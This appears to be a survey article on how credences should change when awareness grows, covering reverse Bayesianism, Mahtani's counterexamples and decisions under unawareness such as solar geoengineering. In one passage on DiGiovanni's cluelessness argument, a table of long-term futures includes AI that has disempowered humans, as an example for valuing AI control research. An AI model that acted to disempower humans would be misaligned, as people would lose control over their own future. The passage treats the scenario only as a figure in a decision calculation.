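P⁺(A | T*) = P(A)

Here T* stands for "how things were before". Among the propositions that were true in every possibility the agent used to recognise, it is the one that covers the fewest of her present possibilities. For the physicist, T* is "Newton's theory is true". For the tenant, it is "the rent is higher, or the same or lower", which leaves out the sale. Steele and Stefánsson think defenders of reverse Bayesianism had this more basic principle in mind, and Richard Bradley endorsed a version of it in 2017.

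Awareness Rigidity gives the right result for relativity but not for the film. The filmgoer has split her old possibilities without adding any outside them, so T* covers all her possibilities and the rule reduces to P⁺(A) = P(A). Her credence in a thriller would again have to stay at 0.5.

It also fails for a coin. In Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and an onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The onlooker therefore has credence 0.5 in heads, 0.5 in tails and 0.5 in "a lion lands face up". Then she becomes aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Her credence in heads should plainly stay at 0.5. If she thinks Stonehenge coins are fairly rare, she might now have 0.45 in lion and 0.05 in Stonehenge. T* is "lion or heads", and

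P⁺(lion | lion or heads) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 0.474

Under Awareness Rigidity this should have been 0.5.

Mahtani pairs the coin with a second case. A guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and has credence 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob, so she also has credence 0.5 in "a tenant is singing". Then she realises that there might be another tenant.

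| | Coin | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| One old possibility | Heads | The landlord |
| The other, described broadly | Tails | A tenant |
| The other, described narrowly | Lion | Bob |
| New possibility | Stonehenge | Another tenant |
| Ratio that should stay the same | Heads to tails | Landlord to Bob |
| Reasonable new credences, for example | 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 | ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓ |

The logical relations and initial credences are the same in both columns. An agent who kept both the broad and the narrow ratio would have no credence left for the new possibility, so she has to change the narrow ratio in the coin case and the broad ratio in the shower case. Mahtani concludes that no restriction on the form of the rule could give the right answer in both cases.

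### The restricted rule

Steele and Stefánsson had tried such a restriction in an earlier draft. They required an agent to keep the ratio between the probabilities of A and B only if the growth in awareness is "evidentially irrelevant" to A versus B, meaning roughly that it favours neither. The coin example meets this condition, because Stonehenge rules out both heads and lion, so heads and lion would have to remain equally likely. If the agent then gives Stonehenge a probability of 0.05, heads falls to 0.475 and tails rises to 0.525, even though a different picture shouldn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails up.

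In response they added a second condition. Let N be the proposition that at least one of the newly discovered basic propositions is true. Their restricted reverse Bayesianism is that P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B) whenever A and B had positive credence and

- the growth is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B: either N rules out both, or P⁺(A | N) / P⁺(B | N) = P(A) / P(B);
- Awareness Rigidity holds for A and B in particular: P⁺(A | T*) = P(A) and P⁺(B | T*) = P(B).

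They intend this only for pure expansions and pure refinements. In an expansion, T* and N divide the new possibilities between them, so

P⁺(A) = P⁺(T*) × P⁺(A | T*) + P⁺(N) × P⁺(A | N)

By the condition on rigidity, P⁺(A | T*) is just P(A). By the condition on relevance, P⁺(A | N) is c × P(A) for some number c, which is the same for B and is 0 if N rules out both. Therefore

P⁺(A) = P(A) × [P⁺(T*) + c × P⁺(N)]

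The bracketed term is the same for B, so it cancels in the ratio. In a refinement, T* covers everything, so the rigidity condition is enough.

The tenant's beliefs about noisy and quiet neighbours meet both conditions, because a sale would not change how likely one is relative to the other. The physicist's beliefs fail the relevance condition, the onlooker's fail the rigidity condition, and the filmgoer's fail both.

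The restricted rule's conclusion follows from its conditions by logic alone, so Steele and Stefánsson do not present the rule as a requirement that someone could break. The rule sorts cases by whether the ratio stays the same. It is also of little use to an agent who is still wondering what to believe, since she would need to know her new credences already to check either condition.

### Beliefs about things one has not considered

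The coin and shower cases differ in what the agent knows about the world. The picture on a coin has no effect on how it lands, whereas each additional resident is one more person who might be singing. Neither fact appears in her initial credences. Mahtani explains the difference by proposing that agents have attitudes even towards propositions they are unaware of, and that these attitudes help determine what they should believe once they become aware.

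Mahtani supports this claim by considering how surprised the guest would be. Suppose the guest runs the kitchen tap, which disturbs the shower, and the singer shouts a complaint that reveals there is a second tenant. If this is the guest's first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, she will be mildly surprised. If she is a close friend of both men and has often stayed in their small flat, she will be astonished. The thought of another tenant had not occurred to her in either version, so the difference would be hard to explain if she had no attitude to it at all. Mahtani describes the attitude as dispositional, meaning that it consists in, or gives rise to, tendencies to react in certain ways, much as a sleeping person still believes that giraffes are mammals.

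Perhaps the guest had a credence in "another tenant" all along, in the sense that she would have accepted some bets on it and refused others. Then she was never unaware of it in the sense that matters to Bayesians, and many supposed cases of awareness growth are not awareness growth at all. Or perhaps her attitude was something other than a credence. On the first view, ordinary conditionalisation is often enough to determine the new credences. Noticing a Stonehenge coin on the table has no bearing on how the other coin will land, so the onlooker's credence in tails stays at 0.5. If something in the singer's tone suggests a stranger, the guest's credence in "another tenant" rises.

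Mahtani offers this only as the outline of an answer, and excludes radically new concepts. It suits the filmgoer, who knew the owner and needed only a prompt. It is less convincing for the physicist, who could hardly have had betting dispositions about a theory she could not yet understand. It also risks circularity, because if the earlier attitude is just a disposition to bet in a certain way once someone mentions the possibility, it predicts the agent's new credence but gives her no reason to think that credence is right.

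### Two defences of the old rule

Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can deny that the ratio between the same two propositions changes. Perhaps "everyone measures the same speed of light" means something different to a physicist who knows relativity than it did when she knew only Newton's theory. Then a new proposition has replaced the old one, rather than the old one becoming more likely. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc. They want to describe the physicist's own point of view, from which she has changed her mind about a single claim. Mahtani adds that if every growth in awareness replaced all the old propositions, no ratios would be left for the rule to preserve.

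Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, develops a more careful version. The agent first revises her awareness, which includes deciding which of her present propositions match old ones. She then extends her credences using a reformulated ratio rule. In the coin case, she could presumably identify the present "tails" with the old one and treat "lion" as a new and narrower claim. In the shower case, she could instead identify "Bob" with the old claim and treat "a tenant" as new and broader. Roussos proposes that agents make these identifications conservatively, preserving earlier reasoning that the discovery has not disturbed, but works this out only for a special case. The approach can handle both of Mahtani's examples, but it moves the hard judgement to an earlier stage, since the agent still needs to know that pictures do not affect coins before she can decide what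 to hold fixed.

The other defence splits the change into awareness growth, which preserves the ratios, and a separate learning step, which alters them. Piermont formalises this idea in *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019). The agent extends her credences to a richer set of possibilities, following reverse Bayesianism, and then conditionalises on what she has learned. An observer who compares only her initial and final credences may see the ratios change even though the agent obeyed reverse Bayesianism throughout.

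This describes discoveries that come with evidence well, such as seeing an unfamiliar coin. It is harder to apply when no evidence arrives. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He becomes less confident that they are having an affair, relative to the possibility that they are just good friends, though he has learned nothing new about what either of them did. Steele and Stefánsson object that the supposed second step would be odd, spontaneous learning that nothing explains.

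One can always invent such a step. The filmgoer could keep her credence in a thriller at 0.5 and then "learn" some event that has probability 0.62 given a thriller and 0.38 given a comedy, which would raise her credence to 0.62. Unless someone can say what the event was, the defence protects the rule from any counterexample and so leaves the rule without content. Mahtani also notes that if the new possibility gets credence 0 in the first step, no conditionalisation in the second can raise it.

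### De Canson's case for orthodox Bayesianism

De Canson questions an assumption behind much of this debate, that orthodox Bayesians can't describe an agent who thinks of something new. Besides the usual rules for credences, the orthodox view holds that the proposition covering all possibilities is a necessary truth. Necessary truths don't change, so the set of possibilities can't expand, and an agent can only learn to divide it more finely.

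De Canson's example is a wrapped book. The recipient thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. De Canson gives her a catch-all, "something else", from the start, and she splits it when she learns what short stories are, as the tenant could split her "???" column. Learning to distinguish poems in verse from prose poems has the same form, because in both cases she can now tell apart things she had lumped together.

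De Canson answers the complaint that nobody can sensibly assign a credence to "something else" by arguing that one can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to list what it covers. If the recipient's friend loves experimental literature, "neither a novel nor poems" may be the most likely option. Someone impressed by how many scientific theories have failed may be confident that all the present ones are wrong. Ordinary propositions can also be hard to assess. A person with no training in physics who hears of supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands them no better than "some other theory".

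De Canson also argues that orthodox Bayesians need the catch-all whether or not awareness ever grows. If the recipient has a credence in "a novel or poems", the laws of probability require her to have one in its negation, which is the catch-all.

Someone who is convinced that every book has to be a novel or a collection of poems has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one. De Canson grants that orthodox Bayesians have no good account of such a person, but points out that they already had this problem, because their theory requires agents to recognise all necessary truths and real people don't.

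The argument shows that catch-alls are more respectable than their critics suppose. It also deals neatly with the coin. If the onlooker had some small credence in "tails, but no lion" from the start, then lion was never quite as likely as tails. But de Canson distinguishes how to describe awareness growth from how credences should respond to it, and addresses the first. The film remains a problem however awareness growth is described. It is already a refinement, and the filmgoer learns nothing, so conditionalisation gives her no reason to move from 0.5 to 0.62. An orthodox Bayesian would have to say that she was irrational either before or after the change. On this view the fault would lie in her first credences, which ignored what she knew about the owner, and the theory has no rule for how real people should repair such faults when they notice them.

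### Arguments that stop agreeing

Bayesians usually support conditionalisation with formal arguments rather than examples, so Pettigrew asks what those arguments imply for awareness growth. He considers three kinds of argument, each with two versions. One version measures success by practical utility, such as money won on bets, and the other by accuracy, which is higher the closer an agent's credences are to 1 in truths and to 0 in falsehoods. All six arguments support conditionalisation when an agent gains evidence, but they support three different norms when her awareness grows.

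| What the argument requires | Result for awareness growth |
|---|---|
| Adopt the plan for changing credences that has the highest expected value | Anything Goes |
| Avoid combinations of credences and plans that do worse than an alternative in every possible case | Weak Reflection Principle |
| Adopt the new credences that have the highest expected value by the lights of the old ones | Conservatism for refinement, Anything Goes for expansion |

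The argument from the best plan breaks down because the agent can't calculate the expected value of a plan for responding to new ideas. When she is waiting for evidence, each possibility she considers determines what she would learn, and so how well her plan would do. But the possibilities she considers don't determine which new ideas will occur to her, so the argument leaves her free to adopt any credences.

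Arguments against guaranteed losses, such as the Dutch book argument about sets of bets that lose money however things turn out, yield the Weak Reflection Principle, which says that an agent's present credences must be a weighted average of the credences she might adopt under her plan. This principle is a weaker relative of Awareness Reflection, which concerns agents who expect to become more aware. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Jan is on the left or on the right. He plans to raise his credence in "right" to 7/12 if he learns to divide the left into socialists and communists, and to lower it to 5/12 if he learns to divide the right into social and fiscal conservatives. He has no good reason for either change, but the two possible credences average to his present 1/2, so the principle allows the plan. For almost any change an agent actually makes, one can imagine an opposite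 change that would have balanced it.

The third kind of argument, which Dmitri Gallow made in terms of accuracy in 2019, is stronger. With suitable measures of accuracy, an agent always expects her own credences to be more accurate than any alternative. Evidence changes this by ruling out possibilities, since she no longer needs to care how accurate her credences would be in them. A refinement without evidence rules out nothing, so she should keep all her old credences, which is the norm Pettigrew calls Conservatism. In an expansion, her old credences don't cover all the possibilities, so she again can't calculate an expected value.

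Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. Suppose someone has credence 1/3 in each of "Jan is a liberal", "a centrist" and "a conservative", and then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. If he has no idea how common any of these views is, he might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four, which would raise his credence in "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2. This example is weaker than the coin example, because it depends on dividing credence equally over whatever categories one has. Doing the same in the coin example would lead the onlooker to give heads a credence of 1/3 when she hears about Stonehenge. Still, Pettigrew only needs the change to be permissible for someone who had no better basis for the original figures.

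Pettigrew thinks old credences guide an agent only while she still sees the world through them. Grief, illness or political upheaval can make people step back from their beliefs, and so can a new idea. New ideas do this more often than new evidence, because people have usually already considered that they might get the evidence. They normally step back only from beliefs related to the new idea. Someone who learns that Jan might be a leftist may reconsider Jan's politics but has no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos there are. Typically, he suggests, people abandon an old credence when they realise that they would now have a different one if they had known of the possibility from the beginning.

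He presents this as a description of what people do and denies that any norm settles when they should abandon their old credences. That seems too permissive. If the onlooker abandoned her credence of 0.5 in heads because of the Stonehenge design, she would seem to have made a mistake.

### Doubt about the old credences

Schipper models an agent who is not fully confident in her credences to begin with. In Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, she has second-order beliefs, which are credences about which set of ordinary credences to adopt. The procedure adapts an idea of Pietro Ortoleva's from 2012 and has four steps:

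1. She assigns a weight to each candidate set of credences.
2. She acts on the candidate with the greatest weight.
3. When her awareness grows, she extends every candidate to the new possibilities by reverse Bayesianism, and divides each old weight among that candidate's extensions.
4. She acts on the extended candidate that now has the greatest weight.

Schipper's example can be adapted to the film. The filmgoer gives weight 0.9 to an even split between thriller and comedy, and 0.1 to a split of 2/3 thriller and 1/3 comedy. She acts on the even split because it has more weight. Then she thinks of language difficulty. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how difficulty is related to genre, so each split can be extended in several ways. Suppose she considers ten extensions of the even split, with weight 0.09 each, and only one of the other, which keeps the full 0.1. That one extension now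 has the most weight, so her credence in a thriller jumps from 0.5 to 0.67, although she followed the ratio rule at both levels. Schipper shows that this can happen however small her initial doubt was.

The result depends heavily on picking one candidate. If the filmgoer instead averaged the candidates by weight, her credence in a thriller would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.67 ≈ 0.52 both before and after. The jump occurs because the even split's weight is spread over ten versions, not because language difficulty has anything to do with thrillers. The model therefore shows an orderly way to abandon old credences, but it does not explain why the filmgoer was right to abandon hers.

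Schipper suggests the procedure for transformative ideas, which undermine the basis for a person's existing credences. This fits the laboratory finding that people eventually gave up their old beliefs when a change might have replaced the whole situation. Schipper still favours the ordinary rule for less dramatic discoveries, partly because economists who study contracts need a way to compare relative probabilities across levels of awareness.

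### What remains of a general rule

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for keeping old credences stable when awareness grows. Conditionalisation works because one can separate the beliefs that the evidence affects directly from those it leaves unchanged, but there is no such clear boundary when someone thinks of a new possibility. Romanovskiy agrees that every simple rule has exceptions but denies that this leaves agents without a method. On his account, an agent can use reverse Bayesianism as one step in a wider procedure even in cases where it fails as a rule.

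Something like this seems right. Pettigrew offers his remark about what one would have believed from the beginning as a description, but it also works well as advice on how to do it. An agent can ask what her credences would now be if she had known of the new possibility all along and had the same evidence. The filmgoer would have started from what she knew about the owner, and arrives at 0.62. The onlooker would always have had credence 0.5 in heads. The guest would have counted three possible singers. The tenant who sees no link between a sale and the level of the rent can keep her ratio of 3 to 2.

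This is a test rather than a formula, because the answers depend on what the agent knows about cinema owners, coins and flats. The answers must still obey the laws of probability, so once the filmgoer has settled on 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, she has to accept 0.62. The physicist has the hardest task, because she must judge how well relativity would have predicted everything that physicists had already observed.

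## Solar geoengineering and decisions that anticipate surprises

Unlike the filmgoer, who did not foresee her new thought, people who make large or unusual decisions often expect to have missed something, and they have to choose before they find out what it is. The main example in Steele and Stefánsson's work is solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. One method would be to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanoes do. When Steele and Stefánsson wrote in 2021, nobody had tried this on anything near the scale needed to counter climate change. The Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative, a body concerned with how to govern it, acknowledged that most of the technique's side effects were unknown.

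Unlike the conservationist with her moth, a policymaker deciding whether to use solar geoengineering suspects that her list of outcomes is incomplete. Economists call this awareness of unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson think the suspicion is reasonable when an action is new, when a decision is unusually complex, or when similar decisions have led to surprises before.

### A column for surprises

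They represent the suspicion by adding a column headed "??" to the policymaker's table. The table here combines all the events she can name into one column, whereas theirs gives each event its own, and the numbers here are only for illustration.

| | Outcomes she can name | ?? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Credence* | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| **Deploy** | +10 on average | −50 | −2 |
| **Refrain** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

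The "??" is a subjective catch-all, so it covers only the kinds of surprise that she herself suspects.

EU(deploy) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = 8 − 10 = −2

So she should refrain, although deploying looks better when she considers only what she can name. Her caution follows from the ordinary calculation and needs no special rule for the unknown.

The answer depends on both the credence and the value she assigns to the catch-all "??". If she keeps the credence of 0.2, deploying has the higher expected utility as long as she values it under "??" above −40. If she keeps the value of −50, deploying is better when her credence in "??" is below 1/6. The answer also depends on her assigning 0 to refraining under "??". A warming climate might also bring surprises, and if refraining were worth −20 under "??", its expected utility would be −4 and she should deploy. A policymaker who enters a bad number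 only in the row for the new technology has largely assumed the answer.

An onlooker can use the same calculation to infer the policymaker's values from her choices. If she would deploy if she were sure that one of the named outcomes would occur, but refuses overall, she must value deployment under "??" at less than −40 (taking the other figures as given). The same method works within a single event. Suppose she values deployment at −20 if it causes severe smog, but at only −5 if it causes smog and leaves other natural systems as they are. If she thinks the smog is equally likely to come alone or with some further change she can't describe, she must value the second case at −35. The method fails if she suspects that every event on her list has some feature she hasn't thought of, because she then has no fully described case to compare with the rest.

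People often reason about vague possibilities. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without asking whether it would be a collision or an attack by magpies, because the details make no difference to the decision. The policymaker, by contrast, thinks the details matter and regrets not having them. Steele and Stefánsson see no other important difference between the two cases, and conclude that she can assess "??" on much the same basis as anything else she can describe only roughly.

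### Where the catch-all's numbers could come from

The most obvious source is the record of past surprises. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed in 2013 that people should reason by induction from earlier cases in which they had missed something. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) write that the lesson Grant and Quiggin draw for environmental interventions resembles Murphy's law, in that unexpected things sometimes happen and are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson would look at narrower groups of similar decisions and draw less sweeping conclusions. For example, people who have changed career before may have found some of the surprises moderately good and others moderately bad.

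What surprises to expect from solar geoengineering depends heavily on which past decisions count as similar. It can be classed as a new technology, like the first computer networks, which had unforeseen consequences that many people welcome, or as an intervention in nature, like the pest controls that went wrong in Australia. Schipper's formulas for the probability of something new are little help because they require a series of observations, and nobody has deployed solar geoengineering before.

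Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, look instead to the agent's attitude to the unknown, which may be fear or excitement. In their example, a patient chooses between two drugs for the same condition. The old one has shown no unexpected side effects, while the new one does better in tests but might have long-term effects that nobody has foreseen. Call such an effect x, for "none of the above". Suppose that success is worth 10 and failure 0, and that the patient has these credences:

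| | Success | Failure | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old drug** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **New drug** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

EU(old) = 6

EU(new) = 7 + 0.1 × u(x)

The patient should take the new drug if u(x), the utility of the unknown, is above −10. Karni and Vierø prove that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if she had such a number. They let her rank options that would deliver x, but only in states where someone discovers a new consequence, since otherwise nobody could settle a bet on it. Her credence in further surprises may fall or rise with experience. As explorers mapped the Earth, less of it remained to discover, whereas biologists had a stronger sense of how much they did not know after the structure of DNA was discovered.

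Steele and Stefánsson regard a general attitude to surprise as a last resort. The patient is presumably worried about what the drug might do to her body, and only a little about the experience of being surprised. The model also has a single value for the unknown in each decision, whichever option brings it about, so it can't represent a patient who fears the unforeseen effects of a drug more than those of a change in diet.

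### Choices that may transform the person making them

The philosopher Laurie Paul (2014, 2015) holds that there is no rational basis for such numbers in some choices. As Steele and Stefánsson describe her view, people can learn what it is like to become a parent, or to gain sight after being blind, only by experiencing it. Facts about other people do not supply this knowledge, and Paul doubts that their testimony does. If what parenthood feels like matters to the choice, a childless person can't know beforehand how much she would value it. She can at most consider whether she wants to find out.

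Steele and Stefánsson agree that the change is radical but deny that it rules out rational choice. They treat it as awareness growth. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness in which she can still function reasonably well, which expands her possibilities. Or she may find that her enjoyment of company now depends on how sociable her child is, which refines the possibilities she already knew about. A prospective parent who expects such discoveries can add a "??" column to her table, as the policymaker did.

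To value what is in the column, she should ask how she would judge it if she had become aware of what she is missing but were otherwise the same. If she is unsure, she can take an average. Suppose she has credence 0.7 that her more aware self would value the unforeseen side of parenthood at +30, and credence 0.3 that it would be −20. Its value to her now is then

0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × (−20) = 15

This simple average is correct only if she expects her credences in the events to stay the same and does not care which values she ends up with. Her evidence for the 0.7 could come from parents who resemble her and from how her earlier surprises turned out.

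This seems a good answer to the claim that rational choice is impossible, because a person can have evidence about whether she will like something without knowing what it is like. The answer is less satisfying if parenthood would change her fundamental values. Steele and Stefánsson advise her to defer only to future selves she considers more enlightened, but she may not be able to tell which those are before the change.

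### Deferring to a more aware self

The same advice applies to credences. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, someone is choosing between going to the beach and staying home to watch a television series. Whether the beach would be pleasant depends on the weather. She has thought of sun and cloud, and suspects she has left out another kind of weather, which is in fact mist. Her credences are 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud and 0.2 in the unknown kind, labelled "??".

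Suppose she expects to raise the last figure to 0.3 once she can say what it stands for, and expects to be no less rational or well informed by then. It would be strange to keep it at 0.2 in the meantime, because she would be disregarding the opinion of someone exactly like her who has thought of more possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson therefore propose Awareness Reflection, which says that if an agent predicts that nothing will happen between now and some later time except that she gains awareness, her credence in any proposition now should equal the credence she expects to have in it then.

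To state this formally, let P be her present credences and P⁺ a set of credences she might have later. Let Q be the proposition that she will have the credences P⁺, with no other change that makes her judgement worse. Then for every proposition A that she can already entertain,

P(A | Q) = P⁺(A)

The rule covers sun, cloud and "something else", but not mist, which she can't yet name. If she has a complete list of later credences she might have, P⁺₁ to P⁺ₙ, with matching propositions Q₁ to Qₙ, the laws of probability give

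P(A) = P(Q₁) × P(A | Q₁) + … + P(Qₙ) × P(A | Qₙ)

Replacing each P(A | Qᵢ) with P⁺ᵢ(A) turns the right-hand side into her expected later credence.

She can obey this rule while expecting to break reverse Bayesianism. Suppose she thinks her credences are equally likely to become 0.6 in sun and 0.2 in cloud, or 0.2 in sun and 0.6 in cloud. Her expected credence in each is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, as the rule requires. But the ratio of sun to cloud, which is now 1, will become either 3 or 1/3. If she dislikes uncertainty about her own future beliefs, she may also act differently from someone who expects no change. She might stay at home to avoid getting to the beach and then coming to believe that cloud is three times as likely as sun.

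### Four bets on the weather

Steele and Stefánsson also give a Dutch book argument for the rule, modelled on one that Bas van Fraassen made in 1984 for ordinary changes of belief. Suppose the beachgoer has credence 0.5 in Q, which here is the proposition that greater awareness will leave her with a credence of 0.3 in sun. But her present credence in sun given Q is 0.4, which breaks the rule. She regards any bet as fair if its price equals its expected value, so a bookmaker can sell her three:

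- Bet 1 pays $100 if Q is true and it is sunny. Her credence in both together is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so she pays $20.
- Bet 2 pays $40 if Q is false. She pays 0.5 × $40 = $20.
- Bet 3 pays $10 if Q is true. She pays 0.5 × $10 = $5.

If Q turns out to be true, her credence in sun is now 0.3. The bookmaker then gives her $30 for bet 4, under which she must pay $100 if it is sunny. She also considers this fair.

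| | Q false | Q true, sunny | Q true, not sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of bets 1 to 3 | −$45 | −$45 | −$45 |
| Bet 1 | 0 | +$100 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | +$40 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | +$10 | +$10 |
| Bet 4 | not offered | +$30 − $100 | +$30 |
| **Net result** | **−$5** | **−$5** | **−$5** |

She loses $5 whatever happens. For bets with a top prize of $1, the loss is P(Q) × (P(A | Q) − P⁺(A)), which is zero when she follows the rule. If P(A | Q) is too low instead of too high, a similar set of bets also guarantees her a loss.

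### When the rule does not apply

The bookmaker can't construct these bets unless P(A | Q) has a value. If the beachgoer has never considered what her more aware credences might be, it has no value, and the weaker version of the rule doesn't constrain her. Steele and Stefánsson argue that she only has to predict how new thoughts might affect her credence in something she already understands, such as whether it will be sunny. This is their reply to the doubt that anybody can predict the effect of thoughts they haven't had.

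Steele and Stefánsson also exclude "epistemic interferences". A mind-altering drug might make someone more aware but less reliable, and an arts festival might leave a visitor with a wholly different system of beliefs that is neither better nor worse than the old one. Neither person needs to defer to her later self. This exclusion is reasonable but hard to apply. Steele and Stefánsson deny that there is any general way to recognise an orderly change of credence, so the agent can't detect an interference from the change itself and has to examine what would cause it.

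Even where the rule applies, it concerns the credences an agent predicts she will have, so it does not forbid any particular change when she becomes aware of something new. If her present and expected credences differ, the rule does not determine which she should revise. Steele and Stefánsson accept that one could read it simply as a description of how a careful person forms her credences, by considering what she might believe if she were more aware and taking the average.

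They defend a parallel rule for preferences, Preference Awareness Reflection. If the beachgoer predicts that she will prefer to stay at home once she can name the missing kind of weather, and that nothing else about her will change, she should not prefer the beach now. If she did, she would be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home before she found out more. People sometimes have good reasons to limit their own later choices. A father who vividly remembers sleepless nights with toddlers may have a vasectomy so that he can't act on a later wish for another child. But he expects to remember less clearly by then what small children are like, whereas the beachgoer expects to know more than she does now.

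So the policymaker can't justify refraining from deployment by saying that it has the higher expected utility now but will have the lower one when she is more aware, because whatever she expects to find out should already affect her figures for "??". The exception is a change in fundamental values, and Steele and Stefánsson allow that planetary-scale geoengineering might change the values of the whole global community.

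### Agents who care about every consequence

The −50 was a guess, and a range of values might have been more honest. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers what such ranges mean for people who give moral weight to all the consequences of their actions, however distant in space or time. He replaces the expected value of an option with its "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which takes four steps to calculate:

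1. List the hypotheses the agent is aware of, and add a catch-all for every possible world they leave out. (Unlike the policymaker's "??", this one leaves nothing out.)
2. Divide each hypothesis into finer ones, which stand in for the detailed possibilities it contains.
3. Give each finer hypothesis a value, and collect all the sets of credences that the evidence leaves open.
4. Calculate the expected value under each set of credences, and keep the whole collection of answers.

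In the geoengineering example, suppose that "??" contains a disaster worth −65 and a benefit worth +10. Under one reasonable set of credences, the disaster is four times as likely as the benefit, so "??" is worth 0.8 × (−65) + 0.2 × 10 = −50 and deploying is worth −2, as before. Under another, the benefit is four times as likely as the disaster, so "??" is worth −5 and deploying is worth 8 − 1 = +7.

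On this account, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable set of credences. Deploying has an expected value of −2 or +7, depending on the credences, and refraining has an expected value of 0, so neither is better. They are not equally good either, because adding 1 to the value of refraining would still not make it better than deploying, so the two options are incomparable. Averaging the two values for deploying would make the options comparable, but DiGiovanni objects that the weights in the average would be as arbitrary as a single guess.

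He argues that the ranges are far wider for someone who cares about all consequences, partly because the possibilities people think of are a biased sample. They depend on a person's interests, reading and friends, and people who are eager to act can think of advantages more readily than drawbacks. Someone who discovers a new drawback should perhaps expect more of them, but it is very unclear how many. Another reason is that even the possibilities people can name are too broad to have a definite value.

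His worked example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have goals their developers did not intend. He supposes that civilisation will soon settle into one of four kinds of long-term future, and estimates how the research changes the probability of each. He says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", as he sees no good reason to prefer others in the same ranges.

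| Long-term future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that has disempowered humans | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Relatively benevolent humans in control | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans in control | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

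The estimates differ only in how good the future would be under relatively benevolent humans, and this difference alone turns a benefit into a harm. The sign also changes if the research raises the risk it was meant to lower by making AI companies complacent, or if it has side effects on other risks, such as war.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
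- If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such reason in either direction.
- Everybody's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds. People would still have other reasons for choosing, such as honesty and compassion, so not every choice would be arbitrary. The argument also does not extend to more local aims, where people understand how things work and have often succeeded before. A policymaker who cares only about the climate and harvests of the coming decades may therefore have enough evidence to compare her options. DiGiovanni would say that she lacks enough evidence if she also gives full weight to the distant future.

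### Replies to DiGiovanni

A common reply is that the good and bad consequences nobody has thought of cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the good or the bad outweighs the other is different from knowing that they are equal, and that any new discovery would upset the symmetry. This seems right. Other critics argue that incomparability violates principles of deference like the one the beachgoer followed. DiGiovanni answers that these principles do not show which option has the better expected consequences, which is what his first premise requires. This answer depends on that premise and is no stronger than it.

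His argument was the subject of *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Aldred and Tremlett report in *Results* (2026) that the accompanying competition drew 76 essays. The winning essays did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni.

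Elliott Thornley won first prize with an argument that DiGiovanni's own standard does justify some preferences. To see how, suppose that a donor has no idea whether some claim is true, so that any credence p between 0.01 and 0.99 is reasonable. Programme A saves 100 lives if the claim is true, programme B saves 100 if it is false, and programme C saves 10 either way. C is incomparable with A and with B. But if the donor tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, the expected number of lives saved is

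0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50

whatever p is. So the coin toss is better than C under every reasonable credence. In general, under standard assumptions, if an option is not best under any reasonable set of credences, some lottery over the available options beats it under all of them. Thornley concludes that people should avoid such options and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one set.

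If lotteries count as options, this refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified. But the policymaker may still either deploy or refrain, because deploying is best under one of her two sets of credences and refraining is best under the other. In Aldred and Tremlett's report, Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, makes the related point that an option can be best on one set of credences and terrible on another, so being best on one set is very weak support for choosing it.

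Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects to requiring unanimity among the sets of credences. An option whose expected value ranges from +1 to +100 is better than doing nothing, but adding one set of credences that extends the range to −1 makes the two incomparable. Vinding suggests comparing options by degree instead, for example by dividing the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Deploying has a midpoint of 2.5 and a half-width of 4.5, and refraining has 0 for both, so the score is 2.5 / 4.5 ≈ 0.56 in favour of deploying. This avoids the sudden jump, but the score depends entirely on the two most extreme estimates, which are often the hardest to justify. Clifton thinks the edges of such ranges are too fuzzy to support even a graded verdict.

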